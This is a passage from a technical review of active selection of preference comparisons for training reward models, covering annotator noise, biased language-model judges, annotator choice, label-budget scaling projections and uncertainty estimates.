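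BAL-PM uses larger batches, but with many annotators, waiting for retraining can still cost more than the labels saved. Suppose 100 people each take five minutes per comparison. Random selection would need 36,000 labels, which would take the group 30 hours. BAL-PM would need only 20 hours of labelling, but retraining between rounds would add about 24 hours, so it would finish about 14 hours later. It would save 1,000 person-hours of labelling, but if the annotators were paid while they waited, the project would also pay for about 2,400 idle person-hours.

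With ten annotators, BAL-PM would finish in 224 hours instead of 300, and paid idle time would fall to 240 hours. The two costs are equal at about 42 annotators. A larger team could avoid most of the loss by giving annotators other work during retraining, or by using a slightly outdated model to choose the next batch while they label the current batch.

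## Whether the gains survive annotator noise

Human labels cost more than simulated ones, and people often disagree about the same pair. Melo and colleagues put agreement between annotators at 60% to 75% in this line of research, where guessing would give 50%. Newer measurements vary more widely. In *TaP* (2025), people agreed on close to 80% of 300 pairs, with ties allowed. Language models agreed with one another on more than 90% of the same pairs. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people who compared the persuasiveness of two arguments agreed only 56% of the time. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled each item, and all five agreed on only about a quarter of the items.

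Annotator noise could hurt active selection more than random selection, because a rule that picks uncertain pairs may keep picking the ones that people can't agree on. Whether this happens depends on what causes the noise and which pairs it affects.

### Random error, disagreement and bias

Some of the noise comes from individuals whose answers change from day to day. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged 75 pairs of chatbot responses again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response 68% of the time overall, 74% when their first preference had been strong, and 59% when it had been slight. The sample is small, and participants could also answer "about the same", so some of the mismatches may not have been reversals. Still, they agreed with themselves only about as often as different people agree with one another in the older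 studies.

Other disagreement reflects lasting differences in taste. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two datasets in which several people judged each pair. They left out pairs on which everyone had at most a slight preference, and still found opposing preferences on 39% of pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other. In samples of the pairs with opposing preferences, they attributed 38% and 44% at least partly to the length or detail of the responses, and about a fifth to prompts with more than one reasonable reading. Errors in the responses played a part in only 14% and 24%.

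*Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a question with more than one acceptable answer. The year of Malaysia's independence could be 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed. In the study, 20 Malaysians rated responses to 107 prompts as acceptable or not, with three people per prompt. For 79% of the prompts, a majority approved at least two of the three responses. People can still prefer one acceptable response to another, so these ratings don't show how evenly people would split if they had to choose one.

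Bias means errors lean in one direction. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, automatic judges chose responses that drew on a user's stored personal details much more often than the users did. Repeated labels of the same pair average out random error, and labels from more people reveal real disagreement, but more labels from a biased judge only make the wrong answer look more certain.

### What random flips do to a label

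Suppose an annotator prefers the first response with probability $p$, but records the opposite of the true preference with probability $e$, whatever the pair. The probability of a label in favour of the first response is then

$$q = (1-e)\,p + e\,(1-p) = e + (1-2e)\,p$$

The Fisher information that a label carries about the reward difference is the squared rate at which $q$ changes with that difference, divided by the variance of the label, $q(1-q)$. Under the Bradley-Terry model, $p$ changes at the rate $p(1-p)$, so $q$ changes at $(1-2e)\,p(1-p)$. The information is therefore

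$$\frac{(1-2e)^2\,p^2(1-p)^2}{q(1-q)}$$

Without flips this reduces to $p(1-p)$, the factor in D-optimal design. Dividing one by the other gives the share of its information that a label keeps:

| True probability $p$ | Kept with 10% flips | Kept with 25% flips |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64% | 25% |
| 0.7 | 60% | 22% |
| 0.9 | 39% | 11% |
| 0.99 | 7% | 1% |

One-sided pairs lose the largest share of their information to flipped labels because their most informative labels are the rare ones against the favourite. When $p$ is 0.9 and a quarter of labels flip, 30% of labels go against the favourite, and three-quarters of those are mistakes. A label for an evenly balanced pair carries 2.8 times as much information as one for a pair at 0.9 when no labels flip, and 6.5 times as much when 25% do.

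Flipping labels at the same rate for every pair therefore does not by itself make near-ties a bad choice. Every rule needs more labels, but a rule that avoids one-sided pairs loses less than random selection. In the earlier worked example, expected information gain also still ranks the disputed pair above the coin-toss pair. With 25% of labels flipped, the members that assigned 0.1 and 0.9 to the disputed pair predict labels with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7. The disputed pair's gain drops from 0.53 to 0.12 bits, while the coin-toss pair's gain stays at zero.

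This calculation assumes a known flip rate. A learner that ignored flips would estimate a reward difference of 0.85 from a probability of 0.7, when the true difference is 2.2. It could still rank the responses correctly, but it would underestimate how much better the preferred one is.

### Noise concentrated on certain pairs

Flip rates probably differ between pairs. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) uses a more general formula in which the rate depends on the pair and on which response the annotator really prefers. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) estimates a separate rate for each pair from features such as reward margin and length, because long responses are harder to compare.

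An average agreement rate can't show whether noise is uniform or concentrated. If each annotator picks a given response with probability $p$, two annotators agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. Agreement would therefore be 75% if $p$ were about 0.85 for every pair, or if people were unanimous on half of the pairs and evenly split on the rest. The Bradley-Terry model already predicts low consistency on near-ties, so that isn't evidence of extra flips either.

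Noise concentrated in particular pairs is a serious problem for selection by predictive entropy, which does not distinguish a split among annotators from the model's ignorance. Suppose a pool has 200 coin-toss pairs, to which every ensemble member assigns a preference probability of 0.5, and 200 unresolved pairs, to which the members assign 0.3, 0.3, 0.95 and 0.95. Predictive entropy is 1 bit for each coin-toss pair and 0.95 bits for each unresolved pair, so the first 200 labels would all go to coin tosses and provide no information. Even random selection would use about half of its labels on unresolved pairs. Expected information gain ranks the unresolved pairs higher, at 0.37 bits each compared with zero for the coin tosses.

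Melo and colleagues blame label noise for BAL-PM's poor results with predictive entropy, but they did not vary the noise to check.

Information gain steers selection away from pairs that split annotators evenly only if the ensemble predicts near-even odds for them. Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary reward models don't. In one dataset, a Bradley-Terry reward model trained on majority labels gave the preferred response an average probability of 0.79 on pairs with high agreement, and its predictions were similarly decisive on pairs that divided annotators. Training on every individual label made the predictions less extreme but still didn't separate the two groups. If ensemble members make confident but opposite predictions about a divisive pair, BALD gives it a high score even though its labels will never settle which response is better.

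Part of the difficulty is that the Bradley-Terry model assigns two responses equal rewards whether annotators are indifferent or evenly split between strong opinions. Zhang and colleagues instead trained models to predict a distribution of rewards for each response. This improved detection of divisive pairs by 0.16 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A selection rule could use such a model to avoid these pairs.

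### The noise in the main experiments

The studies with the best-known savings used very different annotators:

| Study | Source of labels | Randomness in the labels | Label ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dwaracherla and colleagues | Simulator | Bradley-Terry draws, as the learner assumes | About 10 |
| Asghari and colleagues | Simulator | Bradley-Terry draws, as the learner assumes | Over 10, including the gain from online training |
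| Liu and colleagues (SEA) | Reward model | None in the main experiments | 2 to 5 |
| Muldrew and colleagues | GPT-4 | Same answer on over 90% of repeats | About 1.4 to 3.4 |
| Melo and colleagues | People | One recorded label per pair | 1.5 and 3.1 |
| Gleave and Irving | People | One recorded label per pair | No significant saving |

Savings were not smaller where labels were more random. Dwaracherla and colleagues' simulator gave the same answer twice only about 62% of the time, less often than the ten people who redid their judgements after three days. So random answers alone don't rule out a tenfold saving.

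However, the simulators' randomness is unusually helpful to the learner. In a Bradley-Terry simulator, the frequency of contradictory answers depends only on the reward difference, so a learner that uses the same formula can estimate how close two responses are in reward from how often the answers vary. Mistakes people make because they are tired or misread a response don't provide this information. Both simulators also base every answer on a single reward function, which leaves out disagreement between people. The tenfold results are evidence that selection can work with very random labels, but not that it can work with human ones.

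Experiments with recorded human labels include all these kinds of noise, but only one sample of that noise. Zhao and Jun point out that each pair in their data has a fixed label, so their 50 runs differ only in how they split the data into training and test sets. The spread between runs doesn't show how much the results would change if different people judged the pairs.

Noise in the test labels also hides part of any improvement. If a reward model picks the truly preferred response with probability $a$ and test labels flip at rate $e$, its measured accuracy is $e + (1-2e)a$. With 25% flips, a real gain of 4 points appears as 2 points. A study with human test labels can therefore miss a saving that would be visible with a noiseless judge.

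Few experiments on active selection have varied only the noise. SEA kept its lead when GPT-4o mini replaced its noiseless annotator. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) tested DPO without active selection, comparing random label flips with flips that favoured shorter responses. Once the length-based flips reached 20%, a method that explicitly models label noise did worse than ordinary DPO, so a correction for random errors may fail when the errors have a pattern.

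### How selection can expose a judge's bias

A judge whose estimates are right on average over a whole pool can still be biased on the pairs that a rule selects. Suppose a judge gives the longer response a 60% chance of being better, both for coding questions and for casual conversation. People prefer the longer response 50% of the time for coding and 70% of the time for conversation. In a random sample with equal numbers of each, people prefer it 60% of the time, so the judge seems well calibrated. If a rule scores coding pairs as more informative and makes them 80% of the sample, people prefer the longer response in only 54% of the selected pairs. The judge still estimates 60%, so a reward model trained on its labels will overvalue length.

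Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, designed a rule for this problem. A project has a small number of human labels and can buy a larger number from a language model judge, and the rule decides which pairs the judge labels. For a pair with feature difference $X$, their model of the two sources is

$$P(\text{human prefers first}) = \sigma(X^\top\theta), \qquad P(\text{judge prefers first}) = \sigma(X^\top\theta + W^\top a)$$

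Here $\theta$ contains the weights of the human reward, $W$ describes features that might influence the judge, and $a$ measures how much those features influence it. Du and colleagues learn $W$ from older pairs that both people and the judge have labelled, then estimate $\theta$ and $a$ together.

A label that seems to provide information about human preferences may partly reflect the judge's bias. If the longer response is also the more polite one in every selected pair, the judge's labels can't show whether it values politeness, as people do, or just length. Du and colleagues subtract this overlap:

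$$I_{\text{eff}} = A - C D^{-1} C^\top$$

$A$ is the apparent information about the human reward, $D$ is the information about the judge's bias, and $C$ is the overlap between them. If the reward and the bias each have one dimension, all labels come from the judge, and the squared correlation between the two effects is 0.96, only 4% of the apparent information remains after accounting for the bias. Nuisance-adjusted optimal design (NAOD) selects the pairs that leave the most useful information after this adjustment, giving extra weight to errors in $\theta$ that would change which responses the final model produces.

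In one simulation, the judge picked the first response 60% of the time when people were evenly split. Treating the judge's labels as human labels led to about forty times the loss of a model with a term for this bias. Adding too many bias terms also did harm, because they could explain any answer the judge gave, so its labels gave no information about people's preferences.

### NAOD on Chatbot Arena

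Du and colleagues then used 49,635 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between two anonymous models' answers. For these pairs, they took verdicts from 17 language model judges from an existing archive. They combined five human budgets, from 32 to 512 labels, with three judge budgets, from 256 to 1,024, for a total of 15 budgets. They repeated the experiment on 15 random splits of the data, keeping comparisons that shared a prompt or response on the same side of each split.

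The main measure was proxy regret, which is how far the learned reward would move a language model's choices from those under a reference reward fitted to a separate set of human votes. They also measured how well each learned reward predicted held-out votes, by cross-entropy (the average negative log-likelihood) and by accuracy. All the selection rules used the same features and the same final estimation method, including the correction for bias. The table gives averages over judges, budgets and splits:

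| Method | Proxy regret (thousandths) | Cross-entropy on human votes | Accuracy on human votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new labels | 8.86 | 0.6752 | 57.82% |
| Human labels only | 18.25 | 0.6829 | 56.84% |
| Random | 4.88 | 0.6727 | 58.22% |
| Predictive entropy | 13.42 | 0.6784 | 57.10% |
| D-optimal | 2.45 | 0.6703 | 58.19% |
| NAOD without the bias adjustment | 2.81 | 0.6705 | 58.21% |
| NAOD | 1.99 | 0.6699 | 58.27% |

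Most of the reduction in regret came without allowing for bias during selection. D-optimal design halved the regret of random selection, and NAOD reduced it by a further 19%. If regret falls in inverse proportion to the number of labels, as Du and colleagues predict for large samples, random selection would need about 2.5 times as many labels as NAOD to reach the same regret, and about twice as many as D-optimal design. These are rough conversions of averages over very different budgets.

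Selecting by predictive entropy was worse than collecting no new labels. Random flips in the judges' labels can't be the cause, because the researchers directly used each judge's probabilities, which were recorded in the archive. Poor coverage is a more likely reason. The reward had only two features, and a pair with a predicted probability near 0.5 either has almost no feature difference or has one at right angles to the estimated weights. Such pairs reveal little about how strongly people prefer the responses that the model already ranks higher.

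NAOD's benefit was largest for the three judges whose bias overlapped most with the human reward, with squared correlations above 0.95, and absent for Llama 3 70B Instruct, with a squared correlation of 0.46. The benefit also shrank as the judge budget grew. With 1,024 judge labels and at least 256 human ones, D-optimal design did slightly better than NAOD on average, though the difference could be chance.

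The rule also needs a good description of the judge's bias. In a simulation with 960 new labels from each source, NAOD did worse than the version without the bias adjustment when it had learned the bias from 240 older examples, about as well with 960, and better with 1,920. In the Chatbot Arena experiment, the features came from 8,575 comparisons that both people and judges had labelled, almost 17 times the largest human budget. Every method had access to these labels, but a new project would have to buy them. Selection saves labels from the judge, which are usually much cheaper.

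### Why regret fell while accuracy stayed at 58%

NAOD's regret was 59% lower than random selection's, but its accuracy was only 0.05 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.17). One reason is that better predicted probabilities can lower regret without changing the predicted winner, which leaves accuracy the same.

Cross-entropy does reflect such changes, and it was slightly better with NAOD than with random selection. A model that always predicted 0.5 would score 0.6931. Random selection improved on this by 0.0204 and NAOD by 0.0232, about 14% more. The confidence interval for the difference excludes zero.

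The two measures also have different targets. Regret compares the learned reward with a reference that has the same two features, so it could reach zero even if those features predicted human votes badly. Accuracy compares predictions with individual votes, which reflect inconsistency and differences in taste, and include ties that earn half credit whatever the model predicts. NAOD brought the reward closer to the best this simple model could learn, but barely changed how often the model predicted the winner. A team that wants to predict votes would therefore gain very little from NAOD, though one that uses the size of reward differences in training might gain more. Du and colleagues did not train a language model to test this.

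### Choosing annotators as well as comparisons

Another way to deal with noise is to choose who judges each pair. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2024) gives each annotator a reliability $\beta$ for each topic and assumes that the annotator prefers the first response with probability $p = \sigma(\beta\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the true reward difference. An annotator with $\beta = 0$ guesses, and one with a very high $\beta$ almost always picks the better response. The paper's selection rule extends D-optimal design to choose the comparison and annotator together, using the factor $\beta^2 p(1-p)$ in place of $p(1-p)$.

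A less reliable annotator can be more informative when one response is clearly better than the other. If the reward difference is 3, an annotator with a reliability of 2 picks the better response 99.8% of the time, so the label is almost certain in advance. An annotator with a reliability of 0.8 picks it 92% of the time, and the occasional choice of the worse response helps to show how large the difference is. The second annotator's label carries about five times as much information. When the responses are nearly tied, the more reliable annotator is the better choice.

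Liu, Shi and Sun tested the rule in a simulation with 20 annotators and on PRISM, a dataset of human ratings that identifies the annotators. For PRISM, they sorted annotators into 14 groups and prompts into 22 topics, and trained a linear reward model on features from the 7-billion-parameter Gemma. The trained model then picked one of two to four responses to each prompt, and they averaged the scores that people had given to its picks:

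| What the rule chose | Error in reward weights, simulation | Human score on PRISM, batches of 50 | Human score on PRISM, batches of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons and annotators | 1.25 | 69.7 | 69.8 |
| Annotators only | 2.16 | 69.3 | 69.1 |
| Comparisons only | 1.48 | 68.4 | 68.4 |
| Neither | 3.30 | 68.7 | 69.3 |

In the simulation, choosing comparisons accounted for most of the improvement. On PRISM, choosing comparisons alone did worse than random selection, and only the rule that chose both comparisons and annotators beat random selection with both batch sizes, by 1.0 and 0.5 points. An informative comparison may be of little use if it goes to someone whose answer on that topic is close to a guess. But the rule can't choose annotators without reliability estimates, which the researchers had to derive from preference data that a new project might not have.

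They also varied the annotators' reliability in the simulation. The combined rule did better when reliabilities ranged from 0 to 3 than from 0 to 1, which they attribute to having more choice. The wider range also tripled the average reliability, so better annotators may explain part of the improvement. In another test, they gave the rule reliability figures that were too high by random amounts of up to 3, and its performance remained stable. They did not test figures that were too low.

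The method assumes that all annotators share one reward and differ only in how consistently they follow it. Someone who consistently prefers short answers in a group that likes long ones would therefore get a low reliability score, even though their choices contain no random error. For most topics, the rule would tend to send comparisons to people who agree with the majority. This would make the labels more consistent, but the reward model would learn less about everyone else's preferences.

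## Whether the gains survive larger models and larger label budgets

Most experiments on active selection trained models with fewer than ten billion parameters and used fewer than 100,000 labels. The label ratio may differ for a much larger model and label budget, since it could depend on model size, the number of labels, how many labels arrive between updates, and the range of prompts.

### Larger base models

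Melo and colleagues tested the largest models, repeating their Reddit experiment with Llama 3 70B and Mixtral 8x22B (about 140 billion parameters). BAL-PM needed 31% to 33% fewer labels than random selection, about the same saving as with the original 7-billion-parameter model. The larger models predicted rewards much better, but BALD still did no better than random selection, so its failure on the Reddit data was not due to a small base model.

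As in the main experiment, however, Melo and colleagues trained only the small networks on top of the frozen language model, and they compressed the larger models to four bits per parameter. They also used the same summaries and human labels, so the experiment enlarged only the model that reads the summaries, not the one that writes them. It therefore doesn't test Oh and colleagues' argument that selection becomes redundant when a strong model writes the candidates.

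As of December 2026, the largest model trained on all its parameters in a published comparison of active and random selection still appears to be the nine-billion-parameter Gemma used by Asghari and colleagues. *CoAct* (2026) used models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. In one of its tests on GSM8K, the score rose from 23.5 to 31.3 after three rounds with random selection and to 40.6 with its own method. The lead over random selection grew from 6.6 points after the first round to 9.3 after the third, though this was a short run.

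Indirect evidence suggests that larger models have less to gain from active selection. *Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024) used reinforcement learning to train models with 9 to 200 billion parameters. With a 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average gain on three reasoning benchmarks fell from 4.4% for the smallest model to 1.9% for the largest. If preference training improves larger models less, better labels have less room to help. But the larger models may also have started closer to the maximum scores, and reasoning benchmarks are a poor measure of how well a model has learned people's preferences.

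*Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs* (2026) studied how to divide an annotation budget between supervised fine-tuning and preference training. Larger models came close to their best performance under a wider range of divisions, partly because "close" meant within a fixed percentage of the peak, which allowed a larger absolute gap for models with higher peaks. The divisions that worked for small models usually worked for large ones too, so developers could choose a division by testing small models. Nobody has shown that the settings of a rule for selecting comparisons transfer in the same way.

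### The thousandfold projection

Asghari and colleagues predict that 1 million labels collected with their method would match 1 billion labels collected offline. To get this figure, they extend the win-rate curve described earlier, $w(n) = 1 - 0.5(n/a)^{-b}$, which they fit separately to each method. Let $n$ be the number of actively chosen labels and $m$ the number of offline labels that give the same win rate. Setting the two curves equal and taking logarithms gives

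$$\log m = k \log n + \text{constant}, \qquad k = \frac{b_{\text{active}}}{b_{\text{offline}}}$$

The measured result matches 20,000 labels to 200,000, and the projection matches 1 million to 1 billion. Between these points, the active budget grows 50-fold and the offline budget 5,000-fold, so

$$k = \frac{\log 5{,}000}{\log 50} \approx 2.2$$

The active method's exponent must therefore be about 2.2 times the offline one. Starting from a tenfold saving at 20,000 labels, the label ratio at 1 million is $10 \times 50^{\,k-1}$, which is very sensitive to $k$:

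| Ratio of exponents, $k$ | Offline labels needed to match 1 million active ones | Label ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 10 million | 10 |
| 1.5 | 71 million | 71 |
| 2.0 | 500 million | 500 |
| 2.18 | 1 billion | 1,000 |
| 2.5 | 3.5 billion | 3,500 |

Raising $k$ by only 0.1 increases the projected saving by almost half. Asghari and colleagues do not report the fitted exponents or their uncertainty, so readers can't calculate a range for the projection.

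The data end at 200,000 labels, but the projection extends the active curve to 1 million labels (5 times as many) and the offline curve to 1 billion (5,000 times as many). It also assumes there are enough suitable prompts. The experiment used each prompt only once, so collecting a billion labels would require vastly more prompts or many labels per prompt, and the experiment didn't test the latter.

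Even a very good fit is weak evidence about such distant budgets. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, trained reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, chosen without regard to reward and labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. They used the trained models to pick the best of up to 8,192 responses to each test prompt. For the smallest model with noiseless labels, a curve based on $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons, explained 99.2% of the variation in the best reward gain, and one based on $\log M$ explained 99.0%. Curves based on $\sqrt{M}$ or $M$ fitted much worse. Aouad and colleagues did not test the curve that Asghari and colleagues used.

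If the two best-fitting curves agree exactly at 600 and 300,000 comparisons, the $\sqrt{\log M}$ curve needs about 23 billion comparisons to reach the gain that the $\log M$ curve predicts for 1 billion. The projections differ by this much even though the curves are almost indistinguishable in the data.

Theory also leaves open whether the label ratio should grow. In a well-specified reward model with a fixed number of parameters, squared errors eventually shrink in proportion to $1/n$ under both random and active selection, if both cover every relevant direction. The label ratio then approaches a constant, which corresponds to $k = 1$.

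The proportional saving from active selection can grow with the number of candidates when the goal is to find the best response. Aouad and colleagues assume that nobody uses information about rewards to choose the pairs, and one of their proofs compares every pair in a fixed set of responses. For 1,001 responses, that takes 500,500 comparisons. A knockout tournament takes 1,000, because each comparison eliminates one response. With 10,001 responses, the saving grows from about 500-fold to 5,000-fold. But the tournament needs noiseless labels, and the example assumes that one response's reward gives no information about another's. A reward model needs fewer labels because it generalizes between responses, so real savings could grow much more slowly.

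Like the tenfold figure, the projection includes the gain from updating the language model. That gain may grow with the budget, because the starting model's responses become less relevant as the trained model improves. Asghari and colleagues make no separate projection for online training with random pairs.

### Plateaus and exhausted pools

A plateau could make the projection too high or too low. If the active method stops improving first, the label ratio will stop growing. If offline training levels off below the active method's win rate, no number of offline labels will match it, and the ratio will be infinite.

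Hou and colleagues found that gains levelled off when they added prompts, not preference labels. Asghari and colleagues nevertheless cite them as evidence that much more preference data brings only insignificant gains. Hou and colleagues trained a language model on more than 200,000 prompts, using reward models that had already finished training. Scores on mathematics and coding rose quickly and then levelled off, while the reward kept rising. One explanation they give is that errors in the reward model limited further progress. Better labels might reduce those errors.

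Their reward models did keep improving with more data. On mathematics, performance rose almost linearly with the number of questions, up to about 11,000. The labels recorded whether solutions were correct, so the result may not apply to judgments of taste.

*WorldPM* (2025) tested this difference by training models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on about 15 million preference pairs based on votes on StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. On adversarial tests, the prediction loss fell as a power law. On tests with definite answers, the 72-billion-parameter model improved consistently, while the 7-billion one got worse on some of the harder tests. Tests with open-ended answers showed no clear trend at any size. If additional labels barely help on such questions, active selection can't save many labels there. However, the lack of a trend may be partly because StackExchange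 votes are a poor guide to those preferences.

The size of a fixed pool also limits the saving an experiment can measure. If a pool contains $N$ pairs and a rule has used $n$ labels, the measured label ratio can't exceed $N/n$, because random selection can use at most $N$ labels. This limit falls to 1 when the rule has labelled the whole pool, since both methods then have the same data. Melo and colleagues selected about 24,000 labels from a pool of about 92,000, so their final ratio could not have exceeded about 3.8. A tenfold saving could have appeared only within the first 9,200 or so labels.

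Distinct prompts ran out sooner than pairs. BAL-PM chose batches with no repeated prompts for most of the run, but it ran low on new ones as it approached the pool's 14,000. Its choices then depended less on the variety term and more on the information gain. Generating new responses adds pairs but not prompts. The advantage of active selection can also shrink when the pool isn't exhausted, as NAOD's lead over D-optimal design did when the judge supplied more labels.

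### Large batches and stale scores

When many annotators work in parallel, developers have to select many pairs before they can update the model. Within each batch of 320 pairs, BAL-PM updates only its variety scores and keeps the original estimates of information gain.

Such estimates count the same information several times, as with the repeated copies of the disputed pair, and the error grows with the number of related pairs in the batch. In a linear reward model with Gaussian uncertainty, if the first label on an evenly balanced pair provides 0.5 bits, $n$ labels that measure the same difference together provide about $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1+n)$ bits. This gives about 1 bit for three labels and 2 bits for fifteen, whereas adding the original scores gives 1.5 and 7.5 bits. Random selection doesn't use scores, so it avoids this error, though its batches can also contain related pairs.

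Kveton and colleagues' rule avoids some of this by updating its information matrix after each choice, but it still can't account for how the annotators' answers will change the predicted probabilities. In a system that generates new responses, the candidates also become outdated, since they come from a model not yet trained on the current batch.

The thousandfold projection comes from a system that updates after every 64 labels. At that rate, a million labels would require 15,625 updates, which would take about 21 months at one batch an hour. A 20,000-label run needs 313 updates, and collecting a million labels in the same number would require batches of about 3,200. Shen and colleagues found that smaller batches worked better between 125 and 1,000 labels, so batches that large would probably lose some of the projected saving. Asghari and colleagues did not test their selection rule with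 larger batches.

### A wider range of prompts

Covering more prompts can help more than collecting more responses to each one. When Hou and colleagues trained reward models on the same number of mathematical solutions, many questions with a few solutions each worked better than fewer questions with 40 solutions each. For example, about 55,000 solutions could cover 11,000 questions with five solutions each or 1,375 questions with 40. Random selection from a broad pool already gets much of this benefit, and a selection rule that concentrates on a few kinds of prompt could lose it.

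A broader pool of prompts also gives a selection rule more to choose from. Asghari and colleagues reported a larger saving on varied prompts than earlier studies had on narrower ones, but their system differed in many other ways. They left choosing among prompts to future work. No experiment has changed only the range of prompts and measured the effect on the label ratio.

*Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) found that more prompts do not always help. Performance fell when the share of newly collected training data rose from 10% to 20% or 50%, which the paper attributes to a shortage of high-quality prompts. A good selection rule could avoid poor prompts, but a rule that looks for variety may select them. Melo and colleagues warn that BAL-PM could favour nonsensical prompts if the language model scatters them across its feature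 space, making them look unusual. They expect better language models to reduce this risk.

### Uncertainty estimates in larger models

Selection by information gain also depends on whether larger models estimate their own uncertainty well. *RewardUQ* (2026) compared four methods of estimating it:

- an ensemble of small networks on a frozen language model, as in BAL-PM
- an ensemble of adapters, which are small trainable additions to the language model's layers
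- DPO with dropout, as Mehta and colleagues used
- a single linear head with a Gaussian estimate of its uncertainty, similar to the one in APO

The study used Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and Skywork reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion. It trained on three preference datasets with about 62,000 to 273,000 pairs and tested on RewardBench. The adapter and dropout methods needed more compute, so it tested them only up to 4 billion parameters.

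Each method gives every response a reward and a confidence interval. A prediction counts as confident if the intervals of the two responses do not overlap. *RewardUQ* ranks the methods by

$$\frac{C_T}{A + 0.2(1-A)} - \frac{C_F}{(1-A) + 0.2A}$$

where $A$ is accuracy, $C_T$ is the share of all predictions that are confident and correct, and $C_F$ is the share that are confident and wrong. Suppose two models are both 80% accurate. One is confident in 40% of cases where it is right and 2% where it is wrong, as shares of all predictions, and scores 0.42. The other is confident in every four out of five predictions, right or wrong, so its shares are 64% and 16%. It scores only 0.32.

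In *RewardUQ*, model size and initialization affected the results most, and no method was best in every setting. The score improved less and less as models grew, which *RewardUQ* attributes to overconfidence in larger models. Methods that keep the language model frozen did much better when that model had already learned to predict rewards. With a general-purpose model, methods using adapters or dropout did better because they could adjust the model itself.

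Many earlier studies may therefore have used a poor starting point for their uncertainty estimates. BAL-PM, for example, used frozen models with no preference training. A Skywork reward model might have provided better estimates, but its developers trained it on about 26 million preference pairs. A project that can download such a model doesn't have to pay for those labels, but it may also gain less from new ones, so the label ratio could go up or down.

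*RewardUQ* doesn't show whether the gains survive larger models and label budgets, because it measured accuracy and calibration on fixed datasets, not label savings. Its intervals also share a weakness with InfoMax, which is that they treat the uncertainty about each response separately. Its calibration error for intervals penalizes those that are too narrow but not those that are too wide, so an interval from 0 to 1 for every preference probability would have no error, even though it would be useless for selection.

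Larger ensembles also estimate reward variance more accurately. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) gives the relative error of a variance estimated from $K$ members as $\sqrt{2/(K-1)}$, assuming Gaussian rewards. The error is about 71% with five members, 47% with ten and 14% with 100.

These errors matter more when a rule searches many candidates for the highest variance. If 120 unrelated pairs all had the same true variance, the highest estimate would typically be about 2.6 times that variance with ten members and 1.4 times with 100. A larger pool improves the rule's chances of finding an informative pair, but it also makes the rule more likely to pick a pair whose uncertainty it has overestimated.
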